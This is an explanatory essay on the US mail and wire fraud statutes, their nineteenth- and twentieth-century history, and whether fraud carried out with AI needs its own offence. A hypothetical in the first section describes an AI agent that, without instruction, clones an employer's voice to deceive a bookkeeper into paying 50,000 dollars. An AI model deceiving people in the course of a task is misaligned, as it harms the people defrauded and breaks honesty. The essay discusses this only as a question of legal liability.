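# Mail fraud, wire fraud and AI: how criminal law absorbed earlier communication technologies, and whether fraud by AI needs its own offence

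## What the fraud statutes require and how AI is used to defraud

Under US federal law, a person commits mail fraud by planning to deceive someone out of money or property and then using a letter or parcel to carry out the plan. Wire fraud is the same offence committed with an electronic transmission, such as a phone call or an email. Congress enacted the mail fraud statute in 1872 and the wire fraud statute in 1952, long before anyone could buy software that imitates a particular person's voice. Legislators have since proposed offences that name artificial intelligence. Whether these offences would add anything depends first on what the two older statutes already cover.

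Mail fraud and wire fraud are defined in sections 1341 and 1343 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The Congressional Research Service's *Mail and Wire Fraud* (2019) explains that the two statutes are worded so similarly that courts ordinarily apply an interpretation of one to the other. Under either statute, a prosecutor must prove a scheme to defraud, an intent to defraud, a material falsehood, money or property as the object of the scheme, and a mailing or an interstate wire communication. Lawyers group these elements differently, but the content hardly varies. *Mail and wire fraud* (Nathanson, Crispino and McDavid, 2025), for example, lists four. A separate branch, honest services fraud, covers bribes and kickbacks.

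In an invented case that illustrates the list, a man in Ohio finds recordings of the owner of a small building firm in Indiana and feeds them to voice-cloning software. He phones the firm's bookkeeper and tells her, in the owner's voice, to pay 50,000 dollars to a new supplier before the end of the day. The supplier does not exist, and she transfers the money to the man's own account.

### The elements, applied to one phone call

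The scheme to defraud is the plan to cheat the firm by deception. Neither statute defines the phrase. Most importantly, the scheme does not have to succeed. The man commits the offence once he has devised the scheme and made an interstate call to carry it out, even if the bookkeeper hangs up.

Intent means that the defendant meant to deceive. Before 2025 many courts also asked whether the defendant meant to cause some harm, and several appeals courts took that to mean a financial loss. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). A painting contractor had lied about where it would buy its supplies to win public contracts in Philadelphia, and then did the painting well. The Court upheld the convictions because a person who obtains money by a material lie has defrauded the payer even if he gives full value in return. A defendant who honestly believes what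 he tells the victim has a complete defence, but one who deliberately avoids learning the truth does not. It is also no defence that a liar expected his victim to benefit.

Neither statute mentions materiality, the requirement that the falsehood be capable of influencing the person deceived, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that it is an element of both offences. Ellis Neder, a Florida lawyer and property developer, had obtained bank loans with inflated appraisals and sham buyers, and the trial judge left materiality out of the jury's instructions on mail and wire fraud. The Court agreed that the statutes' wording alone would not make materiality an element. But "defraud" was a term from the common law, the law judges develop through their decisions, and by 1872 its settled meaning included misrepresenting or concealing a material fact. Courts presume that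 when Congress uses a common-law term with a settled meaning, it adopts that meaning too, unless the statute indicates otherwise.

The government argued that, because Congress had chosen to punish the scheme and not the completed fraud, a defendant who intended to deceive should be guilty even if his lie could not have influenced anybody. The Court accepted part of this argument. Because the crime is the scheme, the prosecution need not prove that the victim relied on the lie or lost anything by it, as a plaintiff in a civil fraud suit normally would. But the Court did not accept that the lie could be trivial, since a law can punish plans to cheat and still require that the planned lie be capable of influencing someone.

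How much the falsehood must matter is still unsettled. The Seventh Circuit's *Definition of Material*, a model jury instruction for the federal courts of Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, requires only that the falsehood be capable of influencing the recipient's decision. In *Kousisis* the defendants proposed a common-law test, under which a statement is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the defendant knew or had reason to know that the recipient would. The government proposed that a lie is material only if it goes to the essence of the bargain. The Supreme Court did not choose a test because nobody in the case had disputed materiality. The choice makes no difference in the bookkeeper's case, since she paid only because she believed the voice was her employer's.

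It also wouldn't help the man much if the clone was poor and she was unusually trusting. Several appeals courts have said plainly that a victim's gullibility is no defence. However, courts often describe fraud as something that would deceive a person of ordinary prudence, and the Congressional Research Service treats the question as not fully settled.

The 50,000 dollars here clearly meets the requirement that the scheme's object be money or property. Obtaining it must be an aim of the deception, not a by-product of some other aim. The Supreme Court has been deciding for decades what else counts as property.

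The remaining element is the use of a wire. Section 1343 covers "writings, signs, signals, pictures, or sounds" sent by wire, radio or television between states or abroad, which includes a cloned voice on a phone call from Ohio to Indiana. The bank transfer can also satisfy this element if it crosses a state line, even though the bookkeeper sends it herself, because a defendant "causes" a transmission if he could reasonably foresee that it would follow from his scheme. The transmission need not contain a lie. An email the next morning confirming that the money arrived is enough if it is sent to keep her from checking with the owner.

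If the man had lived in the next street and made an ordinary local call, section 1343 might not have applied, because it doesn't cover purely in-state phone calls. Few frauds that use AI will fall outside the statute for this reason. A call between two people in the same state counts if the network routes it through another state, and Nathanson and colleagues add that internet messages meet the interstate requirement even without proof that they passed through a server in another state.

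### Penalties

The maximum sentence for either offence is 20 years in prison, a fine, or both. Until 2002, the maximum prison term was five years. The maximum rises to 30 years, with a fine of up to $1,000,000, if the fraud affects a financial institution or involves benefits paid in connection with a disaster or emergency that the president has declared. The man faces up to 20 years, unless the fraud also affected the firm's bank. He would face up to 30 years if he had tricked a bank into handing over its own money.

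These maximum sentences apply to a single count, and each mailing or transmission is a separate count, so two calls and a confirming email make three offences. Actual sentences are usually much lower. Stamatios Kousisis, the contractor's project manager, received nearly six years on three counts of wire fraud and one of conspiracy, after a scheme that earned his company more than 20 million dollars in gross profit.

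### Why a federal fraud needs a letter or a wire

Every American state already punishes people who obtain money by lying, and state prosecutors do not have to prove that the liar used a telephone. The federal statutes require use of the mail or wires because the Constitution gives Congress no general power to punish crime. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Torres v. Lynch* (2016), Congress may pass only criminal laws that connect to a power the Constitution lists, such as the power to regulate commerce between the states. Most federal crimes therefore have substantive elements, which describe the harm, and a jurisdictional element, which is a fact that gives the federal government power to prosecute. That fact need not be wrongful.

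In *Torres*, the New York and federal arson offences were identical except that the federal one also required the building to be used in interstate commerce, and the Court treated that requirement as irrelevant to how serious the crime was. A jury must still find the jurisdictional fact beyond reasonable doubt, but the defendant need not have known it, so the man in Ohio cannot defend himself by saying he thought the bookkeeper lived in Ohio too. Mail fraud rests on Congress's power over the post office, so even a letter sent across town is enough.

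Mail fraud does not fit this pattern as neatly as arson does. Rakoff (1980), who had run business-fraud prosecutions for the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan, explains why in *The Federal Mail Fraud Statute (Part I)*. In a typical federal crime, such as assault on a federal officer, the substantive element is an act that is already wrong. A scheme to defraud is only a plan, and the law does not punish plans that stay in someone's head, so the mailing has to supply the act. The mailing must therefore help to execute the scheme, and the defendant must at least have been able to foresee it. An ordinary jurisdictional fact does not have to meet either requirement.

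Courts later called the mailing the "gist" of the offence, although Rakoff observed that everyone who commits, prosecutes or judges mail fraud cares about the fraud. He noted the odd result that the number of charges depends on how often the defendant happened to use the post, not on how many people he cheated or how much he took. This is a legacy of the statute's original purpose, which was to protect the mail.

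The mailing or wire element is the only part of either offence that involves technology, and it concerns how a message is sent. Neither offence has an element concerning how the lie was produced, with or without AI.

### Three ways AI can enter the case

In this example, the software is a tool. The man chose the victim, wrote the script and placed the call, and the program supplied the voice. When synthetic media (sound, images or video that software makes or alters) are used in fraud, they are usually tools in the same way. Examples include cloned voices, deepfakes (realistic false video or images of a real person) and photographs on invented profiles. Fluent text for a false email is also a tool of this kind. The plan and the intent are entirely the man's, and the cloned voice has the same legal role that forged letterhead would have had in 1872.

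Suppose instead that he uses an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, sending messages and making transactions on its own. He tells it to get $50,000 from a small firm by posing as its owner. The agent picks the firm, works out who keeps the books, finds recordings of the owner, calls the bookkeeper and answers her questions live. The man may never learn her name, but he devised the scheme and meant somebody to be deceived, and the foreseeability rule covers calls he never heard. Using an agent mostly changes the scale of the fraud and how it is proved. If the agent sent ten thousand emails to carry out the scheme, each could in principle be a separate count, and the best evidence of his intent might be the instructions he typed.

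The hard case is an agent that deceives without being told to. An honest software company might give an agent the job of renewing customers' contracts. After two emails go unanswered, the agent phones a customer's bookkeeper in a clone of her employer's voice and tells her to renew for 50,000 dollars. The falsehood is material, the object is money, and the call crossed a state line. After *Kousisis*, it makes no difference that the customer gets working software for its money. But no person planned to deceive the bookkeeper. Foreseeability loosens only the required link between a defendant and a transmission, so a prosecutor must still prove that someone had a scheme and intended to defraud. Who, if anyone, should be held responsible for such an agent therefore has little to do with the cloned voice and is mainly a question about mental state, meaning the intent, knowledge or recklessness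 that a prosecutor must prove.

Real cases may fall between an agent told to deceive and one that deceives without instruction. Suppose a manager tells the agent to get the renewals "by whatever works" and then deliberately avoids reading its call logs. He comes close to the deliberate blindness that courts do not accept as a defence, even though he never ordered a deception.

### Naming the technology or leaving it out

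Legislators can respond to fraud by AI with three kinds of law. A technology-neutral offence defines the crime by the wrong done, whatever tool the offender used. A technology-specific offence includes the use of a named technology as an element, as a statute against obtaining money with a cloned voice would. A penalty enhancement raises the sentence for an existing offence when the prosecutor proves a specified fact. The 30-year clause for frauds on banks is an enhancement, and so would be a law that added five years to the sentence for wire fraud if the offender used AI.

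The mail and wire fraud statutes are technology-specific in form, because a prosecutor must prove use of the mail, wire, radio or television. But they are neutral with respect to AI, since no element depends on whether a voice was human or computer-generated.

The differences would matter at trial if the man in Ohio turned out to be a gifted mimic who used no software. The wire fraud charge would be unaffected. Under an enhancement for AI, he would still be guilty of wire fraud and would escape only the added years, but a charge of fraud by cloned voice would fail. An enhancement could not cover the uninstructed agent, because there is no underlying offence to enhance. A new offence could, but only if it required less than an intent to defraud, and a legislature could make that change without mentioning AI.

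Lawmakers also don't have to choose one approach permanently. Nathanson and colleagues note that prosecutors have sometimes used the mail and wire fraud statutes as a stopgap against a new kind of fraud until Congress passed a more specific law.

Several kinds of evidence bear on which approach suits fraud by AI, and none can replace the others. Statutes and court decisions establish what a prosecutor has to prove, but the decisions come disproportionately from disputed cases and are a poor guide to routine ones. The track record of older laws that singled out one technology is the closest thing available to a test of the technology-specific approach. Loss figures and experiments can indicate whether AI makes fraud more common or more persuasive, but even a large loss may come from conduct that is already a crime. A conviction under existing law shows that the law was adequate for that defendant,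 but it is not evidence about frauds that nobody detected or charged. Much of the argument about uninstructed agents has to come from legal theory, which can be used to work out who ought to be responsible but not what a jury would do. Pending bills are evidence of what legislators want to punish, and their definitions can be checked against cases like the bookkeeper's before any court has to apply them.

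## The mail fraud statute from 1872 to 1909: its text, the divided courts and the amendments

The first mail fraud statute was section 301 of the postal act of 8 June 1872, a general revision of the postal laws with 327 sections. The section was wordier than today's version and arguably much narrower. Rakoff reprints it and, following an 1895 Supreme Court decision, divides the offence into three elements. The defendant must have devised a scheme to defraud. He must have intended to carry it out by opening correspondence with someone through the post office, or by getting that person to write to him. And he must have posted or collected a letter in carrying out the scheme.

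Congress later removed the requirement that the scheme involve planned correspondence. Suppose a man meant to swindle his neighbour face to face and posted one letter along the way. He met the scheme and mailing elements, but on the most natural reading of the earlier text he had not committed the offence, because he had not planned to carry out the scheme through the mail.

Much of the remaining text concerned the post office. The section described the offender as "so misusing the post-office establishment", but those words added nothing to the three elements a prosecutor had to prove. The maximum fine was 500 dollars and the maximum prison term was 18 months. One indictment could charge up to three offences if the defendant committed them within the same six months. The judge had to pass a single sentence for all of them and base it especially on "the degree in which the abuse of the post-office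 establishment enters" into the fraud. Read literally, this meant that a swindler who took a victim's savings with one letter deserved a lighter sentence than one who mailed a thousand circulars and earned nothing.

The limit of three offences mattered little, because the Supreme Court held in *In re Henry* (1887) that it applied only to the charges in a single indictment. A prosecutor who wanted to charge a fourth offence could bring a second indictment.

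### Why the statute dwelt on the post office

Rakoff found no congressional debate or committee report that explained section 301, so he worked from its wording and the politics of the time. Before the Civil War, many people thought Congress could run the mail but could not police what people sent through it. In 1835 President Andrew Jackson asked for a ban on mailing "incendiary publications" about slavery to the southern states, but the Senate concluded that Congress had no power to impose one.

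After the war Congress became bolder. In 1868 it banned mailing letters or circulars about lotteries, but by 1872 nobody had tested that law in the Supreme Court. Section 301 went further because it covered letters that were innocent on their face, unlike lottery circulars, if they helped along a fraud that was at most a crime under state law. The Supreme Court had meanwhile begun to strike down some of the other laws that Congress passed in those years.

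Rakoff therefore suggests that the drafters wanted a general law against fraud and presented it as a law protecting the mail so that judges would uphold it. His evidence is mostly that the postal language was useless. The phrase about misusing the post office had no legal effect, and he could not see how any judge would apply the sentencing instruction in a principled way.

Abrams (2021), in *Uncovering the Legislative Histories of the Early Mail Fraud Statutes*, takes the postal language at face value. His main evidence is a letter of February 1866 from Joseph Ware, the Post Office Department's solicitor, asking for a law against fraudulent lotteries and "gift enterprises", which were lotteries under another name. Ware described a New York firm that mailed circulars to country people and kept the money they sent in. When they complained, the firm told them either that their money had never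 arrived or that their prize was in the post. The victims blamed the post office, whose clerks spent a good deal of their time answering hundreds of complaints.

These harms were real and varied from one scheme to another. A swindler who blamed the post office for missing prizes did it more damage than one who didn't. Abrams argues that judges were meant to weigh these differences under the sentencing instruction, which Rakoff thought nobody could apply.

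He also connects Ware's letter to the statute. The lottery law of 1868 looks like a response to the letter, but legislators removed its criminal penalty before passing it. According to the U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *History of the Mail Fraud Statute*, postal employees were reluctant to enforce the law because an 1836 law punished them harshly for unlawfully detaining letters. In March 1870 a committee advising the Postmaster General, with Ware as a member, urged Congress to go "to the extreme limit of its power" against lottery swindlers. Less than three months later the House postal committee introduced a bill that contained the mail fraud section.

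That December, Representative Farnsworth of Illinois, who chaired the committee, made the one floor remark that scholars usually quote. He told the House that certain sections would stop frauds by "thieves, forgers, and rapscallions generally" in the big cities, who fleeced innocent people in the country. Abrams points out that the House was debating a different section, the lottery ban, which a colleague wanted to delete because it had no means of enforcement. The House kept the ban and, straight after Farnsworth's speech, gave it a criminal penalty. By then the ban also covered letters about schemes to defraud the public, so the 1872 act ended up with two overlapping offences. Abrams thinks that if the penalty had come a few months earlier, nobody might have bothered to draft the mail fraud section.

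Abrams has clearly shown that the record contains some evidence, but his case about what the drafters of section 301 intended is weaker. No committee report explained the section, Ware's letter supported a narrower bill six years earlier, and Abrams calls it speculation that Ware had a hand in the drafting. He also concedes that a person could commit the offence without causing the post office any trouble, which is odd in a law meant to protect it. The two explanations are compatible, since a committee could be genuinely tired of angry letters about missing prizes and also know that a law about the mail was more likely to survive in court than a law about fraud.

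Prosecutors generally used the lottery ban against the lottery frauds that had troubled Ware, because it required them to prove little more than that the defendant had posted lottery material. Abrams found no lottery frauds among the reported section 301 cases of 1872 to 1889. He also found no decision that discussed harm to the post office when fixing a sentence. Judges may still have followed the instruction, since appeals courts generally did not review the length of sentences and a trial judge could have applied it regularly without this appearing in the law reports.

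### The constitutional danger passes

On 23 February 1877, a man named Jackson posted a sealed envelope in New York City, addressed to J. Ketcham in Gloversville, New York. It held circulars for the Kentucky State Lottery, according to the lower court's opinion in *Federal Cases*. Anthony Comstock, a postal agent and campaigner against vice, arrested dozens of lottery dealers in this period, including Jackson, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Ex parte Jackson*. The trial court fined Jackson 100 dollars and ordered him jailed until he paid.

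His challenge led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ex parte Jackson* (1877). Jackson's lawyers argued that Congress had given the post office a monopoly on carrying letters and so had a duty to carry them. They said that if Congress could refuse a letter about a state-authorised lottery, it could refuse any business letter that a majority of its members disliked. Justice Stephen Field, writing for a unanimous Court, answered that the right to decide what the mail carries necessarily includes the right to decide what to exclude. He thought the senators of 1836 had doubted this only because they assumed that Congress could also stop newspapers and pamphlets from travelling any other way, which he held it could not do.

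Field also limited enforcement by barring postal officials from opening sealed letters without a warrant. They could still prove a letter's contents through the person who received it, and victims of fraud were often willing to testify.

The decision concerned the lottery law, but its reasoning plainly covered section 301 as well. The U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed it in *In re Rapier* (1892), where the challengers argued that punishing lotteries was a matter for the states. The Court replied that Congress could deny the mail to a wrongful enterprise even if it had no power over the wrong itself. By Rakoff's count, only one reported decision in the rest of the century considered a constitutional objection to the mail fraud statute. If the drafters had included the postal language to protect the statute from constitutional challenge, that protection had become unnecessary within five years.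 Congress nevertheless left the words in place until 1909, and judges had to decide what they meant.

### Fifty cents, a backdated postmark and a correspondence school

Some judges read the postal language as a limit on the kinds of fraud the statute covered. In *United States v. Owens* (1883), a man who owed a distillery $162.50 mailed it fifty cents in coin, with a letter saying he had enclosed the full amount. Perhaps he hoped that a careless clerk would credit him, or that he could later blame the post for the missing money. The federal court in Missouri dismissed the indictment. The judge doubted that Congress wanted to bring every quarrel between a debtor and a creditor into federal court whenever they wrote to each other. He relied particularly on the sentencing instruction and concluded that the statute was aimed at "common schemes of fraud" in which swindlers sent out circulars to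 trap the unwary.

Rakoff notes that Owens's fraud depended entirely on the mail. Owens could hardly have handed over fifty cents in person and passed it off as $162.50. So if the test was how much a fraud depended on the mail, Owens should have stood trial.

A Pennsylvania court followed *Owens* in *United States v. Mitchell* (1888). Mitchell had let his accident insurance lapse and had an accident two days later. He then persuaded a postal employee to backdate the postmark on the letter carrying his three-dollar renewal premium. The judge accepted that this was a scheme to defraud and that Mitchell had used the mail to carry it out. But he held that Congress had a different type of scheme in mind, which he did not define.

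*United States v. Clark* (1903) did supply a test, but the result was worse, because hardly any fraud would meet it. The defendants had mailed circulars that falsely promised individual lessons by post, which sounds much like the fraud the judge in *Owens* had described. But because the victims lived nearby, the judge reasoned that canvassers or newspaper advertisements could have reached them just as well, so the mail was not essential and the statute did not apply. Few other courts adopted this test.

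### Counterfeit money, forged letters and blackmail

Other judges read the same postal language as a reason to cover every kind of fraud. They thought Congress wanted to keep fraud out of the mail, so once a dishonest person had used the mail, the kind of fraud hardly mattered.

The earliest example, *United States v. Jones* (1882), involved a common racket. Dealers wrote to strangers offering counterfeit banknotes, which they called "green articles", at a fraction of their face value. Some dealers supplied the notes. Others ran what was known as the sawdust swindle. They took the money and sent a box of sawdust or waste paper, knowing that a customer who had tried to buy counterfeit money would not go to the police. Jones had written to a man named Bates, and there was no evidence that he meant to cheat Bates. The New York court still held that Jones had violated the statute. It reasoned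 that someone would eventually lose by accepting the notes, and that the "gist" of the offence was the abuse of the mail.

In *United States v. Loring* (1884), the defendants took money from investors to speculate in commodities and planned to keep it. They objected that this was not fraud under the common law or their state's law. The Illinois court replied that it did not have to be, as long as they had meant to defraud people and had used the post office to do it.

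*Weeber v. United States* (1894) stretched the mailing element. Weeber wanted to collect a debt from a man named Stephens. He forged a letter to himself from the United States Attorney, asking about Stephens, and posted it. When it arrived, he left it sealed and had it delivered to Stephens as if someone had intercepted it, hoping to frighten him into paying. This hardly seems like opening correspondence with another person, since Weeber had written to himself. Justice David Brewer, sitting as a circuit judge, upheld the conviction because the mailing was a "necessary or convenient step" in the scheme.

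In *United States v. Horman* (1901), the courts also read the word "defraud" broadly. Horman wrote to three people, threatening to expose scandalous crimes he said they had committed unless they paid him 7,000 dollars. The indictment charged that he knew of no such crimes, so the prosecution could point to a lie, but the trial court thought a lie was unnecessary. It considered any scheme to get another man's money wrongfully, without giving anything of equal value in return, a scheme to defraud. The appeals court agreed on much the same ground. On that definition, a robber who posted a letter while preparing a robbery would be guilty of mail fraud.

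The Supreme Court rejected the definition in *Fasulo v. United States* (1926). The defendant had used the mail to demand money with threats of murder or bodily harm. The Court held unanimously that this was not a scheme to defraud, and that the rule in *Horman* went beyond what the statute's words could fairly mean. Lower courts were still citing *Horman* in the 1970s, sometimes without mentioning *Fasulo*.

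### Why neither reading worked

The judges who read the statute narrowly had the more natural reading of the text, since they tried to give every phrase some effect. But most frauds use the mail incidentally. A swindler posts a letter because it is cheap and convenient, and he could usually have done something else. A court that asks whether the mail was essential therefore learns little about how bad the fraud was or whether the states could deal with it.

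The broad reading made the mailing easy to identify but set no limit on what counted as fraud. Judges who had called the mailing the real offence saw little need to define "scheme to defraud", and *Horman* shows what could result.

The outcome depended a good deal on the judge and the district. The judge in *Clark* wrote that federal law was not meant to support the credit system, and complained of prosecutions over bad debts. Courts in North and South Carolina had already treated it as mail fraud to order goods by post without meaning to pay. Rakoff thinks that social sympathies explain part of the difference, but that the best predictor was how angry the facts made the judge. The dismissed cases tended to be petty, like Mitchell's three-dollar premium.

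That is a plausible reading of the opinions, though they are a skewed sample. Cases in which the defendant pleaded guilty, or the defence lawyer raised no objection, usually produced no opinion. The reported cases show that courts disagreed about the same words, but not which reading prevailed in ordinary prosecutions or how many cases prosecutors dropped because they expected a strict judge.

The split had a lasting and apparently unplanned effect on the meaning of "scheme to defraud". A court that dismissed a case because the mail was not central enough had no reason to decide whether the conduct was fraud. Nearly all the narrow decisions were therefore about the mail, and almost the only decisions on what "scheme to defraud" meant came from judges who read the phrase broadly. When Congress later removed the postal language, the narrow decisions no longer had a basis in the statute's text,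 but the broad definitions remained.

### The slang of 1889

Congress first intervened on 2 March 1889, when it inserted a long passage about counterfeit money into the mail fraud statute. The passage covered schemes to sell counterfeit money or anything "held out to be" counterfeit. It also named "the sawdust swindle" and dealings in what people commonly called "green articles", "green coin", "paper goods", "United States goods" and "green cigars". A closing phrase covered any other names people used for the same things. The act also made it an offence to use a false name or address when carrying on such a scheme through the mail.

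Rakoff knew of no record explaining the list and saw it as a reaction to the disagreement among the courts. Abrams found a more specific cause, again involving Comstock. The House Judiciary Committee had sent the Senate a bill creating a separate offence of mailing an offer to sell an "imitation" of any coin, note or bond. Comstock, who had by then been a postal inspector for about fifteen years, wrote to object. In a year and a half he had received more than 1,500 complaints about people who pretended to sell counterfeit money, and very few of their circulars advertised an imitation of anything. They offered "green articles" or "queer coin". He recommended a different bill, which amended the mail fraud statute and listed the slang terms, and Congress passed it with some changes.

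Comstock's objection was fair against the House bill but much weaker against the existing statute, which named no goods. A man who took money for counterfeit notes and sent sawdust had a scheme to defraud, no matter what he called the notes. Farnsworth had described this trick to the House in 1870 and said the original section would stop it. Abrams adds that a prosecutor could have called a witness to explain the slang.

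The rest of the amendment was more useful. A dealer who really supplied counterfeit notes did not deceive his customer, and not every court would have followed *Jones* in calling that fraud. A dealer charged with selling counterfeits could claim that he only swindled his customers, while one charged with swindling could claim that he really supplied the notes. Abrams infers that Congress put both kinds of conduct in one statute so that prosecutors could charge both and let the jury decide. Comstock does not give this reason in his letter, but it fits the statute's text.

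Congress had apparently added the list to widen the statute, but in *United States v. Beach* (1895) a court in Colorado read it as narrowing the statute. The defendant had tricked someone into an expensive journey for a job that did not exist. The court thought that "scheme to defraud" might have covered this on its own. But because Congress had now named particular swindles, the court confined the general words to schemes of the same sort, which brought the swindler a gain. Beach had gained nothing, so he went free.

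Most appeals courts disagreed. Between 1897 and 1904 the Third, Sixth and Eighth Circuits held that the amendment had extended the statute and left the old words intact. But the Seventh Circuit still drew a negative inference from the list in 1913. In *Stockton v. United States* the defendant had sold marked cards and loaded dice by mail, knowing that his customers would cheat with them. The court reasoned that if selling the means of cheating already counted as the seller's own scheme to defraud, Congress would not have needed to add counterfeit money to the statute. Congress had not added dice, so the conviction could not stand. Bills that name AI could invite a similar inference.

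In 1909 Congress kept the slang and added "green goods". The terms stayed in the mail fraud statute until 1948, when Congress deleted them in a codification of the criminal laws that was not supposed to change their substance. The counterfeit-money clause survives in section 1341, so a person can still commit the offence by using the mail to sell counterfeit notes to a buyer who knows they are counterfeit.

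### False promises

Neither the general words nor the 1889 list settled whether it could be fraud to make a promise without intending to keep it. At common law, the crime of obtaining money by false pretences required a lie about an existing fact, such as a false claim to own a mine. On the traditional view, a man who promised to pay next year but never meant to had told no such lie.

The defendants in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Durland v. United States* (1896) relied on this rule. They had used the mail to sell bonds of the Provident Bond & Investment Company, which promised to pay $1,000 to a buyer who paid in $5 a month and met other conditions. The prosecution argued that the defendants meant to keep the payments. They replied that they had only made promises about the future.

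Brewer, now writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, rejected the defence. Congress had written "any scheme or artifice to defraud", and he thought the statute would lose its value if it left out frauds that worked by "the allurement of a specious and glittering promise". Rakoff regards the common-law distinction as illusory, because a person's intention when he makes a promise is itself an existing fact.

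Ware's letter gives *Durland* some unexpected support. In 1866 he complained, among other things, that state laws on false pretences could not reach people who took money on a promise and did not keep it. If that complaint lay behind the federal statute, Brewer filled the gap that the Post Office had wanted filled thirty years before, though he argued from the statute's wording and general purpose.

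A century later, in *Neder*, the Supreme Court explained that *Durland* had extended the statute beyond the old crime of false pretences but had not held that it covered more than common-law fraud, so materiality could still be an element. The Court in *Durland* did not discuss how central the mail had to be, and it did not return to the statute's scope for almost eighteen years.

### The amendment of 1909

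Congress finally removed the postal language on 4 March 1909, in a general revision of the criminal laws.

| | 1872 | 1909 |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | "Any scheme or artifice to defraud" | The same words, plus schemes to obtain money or property by false "pretenses, representations, or promises", plus the counterfeit-money passage of 1889 |
| Planned use of the mail | The defendant must have meant to work by correspondence through the post office | No requirement |
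| The mailing | Posting or collecting a letter while carrying out the scheme | Much the same, plus knowingly causing a delivery by mail |
| "Misusing the post-office establishment" | Included | Removed |
| Maximum penalty | 500 dollars and 18 months | 1,000 dollars and five years |
| Sentencing instruction | Fit the punishment to the degree of postal abuse | Removed |
| Charges in one indictment | Three within six months | No limit |

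The word "promises" matches the holding in *Durland*. The more important change was that a defendant no longer had to intend any use of the mail when he made his plan. A swindler who meant to cheat his neighbour face to face could now be guilty because of one letter posted along the way.

Rakoff reads the deletions as a flat rejection by Congress of the narrow decisions. Abrams's research complicates that reading by tracing the changes to a commission that Congress had set up to revise the federal laws. In its 1901 report, the commission explained one of them, the removal of the words about opening correspondence. It said the words were not needed to make the conduct criminal or to give the federal government jurisdiction, and they added something for the prosecution to prove. The commission cited *United States v. Smith* (1891), in which a Wisconsin judge had thrown out a case against a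 medical quack because the quack found his victims through newspaper advertisements. The judge had remarked that the requirement partly defeated the statute's purpose.

Ware had argued in 1866 that mail swindles flourished because circulars were cheaper than newspaper advertising. Twenty-five years later, however, a swindler who paid for newspaper advertising escaped a statute focused on correspondence.

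The commission gave no reason for deleting the sentencing instruction, and members of Congress may not have noticed the deletion when they voted on the bill. The congressional committee's report printed new wording in italics but did not mark deletions. Senator Heyburn, who managed the bill in the Senate, mentioned one change to the section and said the others were obvious and needed no explanation. Abrams finds it stunning that Congress could turn a law protecting the post office into a general federal fraud offence, apparently without discussing it.

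So Rakoff is right about the amendment's effect, and right that someone meant it to remove the obstacle in *Smith*. But that was the commission's intention, and there is little evidence that Congress as a whole shared it. Comparing the two texts shows what changed in 1909, but not who understood the change.

In *United States v. Young* (1914) the Supreme Court applied the new wording as written, requiring both a fraudulent scheme and a mailing for the purpose of executing it. The purpose requirement later let defendants dispute how closely a mailing must serve the fraud. In *Badders v. United States* (1916) the defendant argued that Congress could not punish a fraud outside its powers merely because somebody had posted a letter. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the argument briefly. Congress could regulate the posting of letters, he wrote, and could forbid it when it furthered a scheme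 that Congress considered contrary to public policy, whether or not it could forbid the scheme itself.

Judges kept using the old reasoning long after Congress had deleted the words it was based on. In *United States v. States* (1973), the Eighth Circuit upheld mail fraud convictions for stuffing ballot boxes in a state primary election. It cited *Durland* and *Horman* and explained that courts should define fraud broadly because the statute's purpose was to prohibit misuse of the mails.

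## The wire fraud statute of 1952 and each new medium

In 1950, a swindler could advertise nonexistent goods on the radio and collect the money without committing mail fraud, as long as nobody used the mail. *Senate Prods House* (Berlyn, 1951), an article in a broadcasting trade magazine, reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, asked Congress in February 1951 for a radio fraud law similar to the postal one. Representative Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill. In its report on the bill, *Amending title 18, United States Code, with respect to fraud by wire*, the committee argued that radio and television had given rise to frauds that relied entirely on the airwaves and so fell outside the mail fraud statute.

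Senator Pat McCarran, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, answered the FCC with an irritated letter. The Senate had already approved a radio fraud section in a larger communications bill, and he could not see why the FCC wanted a separate one. He also objected that a station owner might use the new crime as an excuse to keep almost anyone he disliked off the air. His other objection was that the law would give the federal government criminal jurisdiction over frauds committed by radio, which it only regulated, whereas it ran the mail itself.

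The second objection mattered more because Congress's power over the post office, which supported the mail fraud statute, did not extend to telephone lines or private radio stations. A federal wire fraud law had to rest on Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce, so Congress required an interstate transmission. By 1952 the Supreme Court read that power so broadly that Congress could probably have covered many local calls too, but it did not try to.

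According to Television Digest (1952), Congress passed the larger bill, a compromise between the two houses, on 2 July 1952. It became law two weeks later. Most of the act concerned broadcasting licences and the FCC's procedures, and the new crime, section 1343, came almost at the end.

Congress copied the definition of the fraud word for word from the mail statute as amended in 1909 and kept its maximum penalty. It left out the passage on counterfeit money. It also left out the words that made it an offence to collect a letter from the post, so section 1343 covers only someone who transmits a communication or causes its transmission.

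The new element was an "interstate wire, radio, or television communication", and Congress listed what it could carry, from writings to sounds. The list closely follows the definitions of wire and radio communication in the Communications Act of 1934 and mentions no device for sending a message.

### The amendments

Within three years, the word "interstate" in the statute had caused a prosecution to fail. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Fraud by Wire, Radio, or Television* (1956), prosecutors in California charged a man with carrying out a fraud by telephoning Los Angeles from Mexico. He won dismissal by showing that his call was international and therefore not interstate. The attorney general asked Congress to extend the statute to international calls, which he said would also protect Americans from fraudulent stock promoters telephoning from Canada. Neither the State Department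 nor the FCC objected. The amendment, *S. 3674, act to amend sec. 1343 of title 18*, became law on 11 July 1956, less than four months after the attorney general's letter.

Most later changes concerned punishment, and Congress usually made them to both statutes at once.

| Year | Change | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | "Interstate" communication becomes communication "in interstate or foreign commerce" | Wire |
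| 1989 and 1990 | Maximum rises to 20 years, then 30, for a fraud that affects a financial institution | Both |
| 1994 | Deliveries by private and commercial interstate carriers count as well as the post | Mail |
| 2002 | Ordinary maximum rises from 5 years to 20 | Both |
| 2008 | The 30-year maximum extends to frauds connected with declared disasters and emergencies | Both |

The increase in 2002 was part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in response to the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom rather than to any change in technology.

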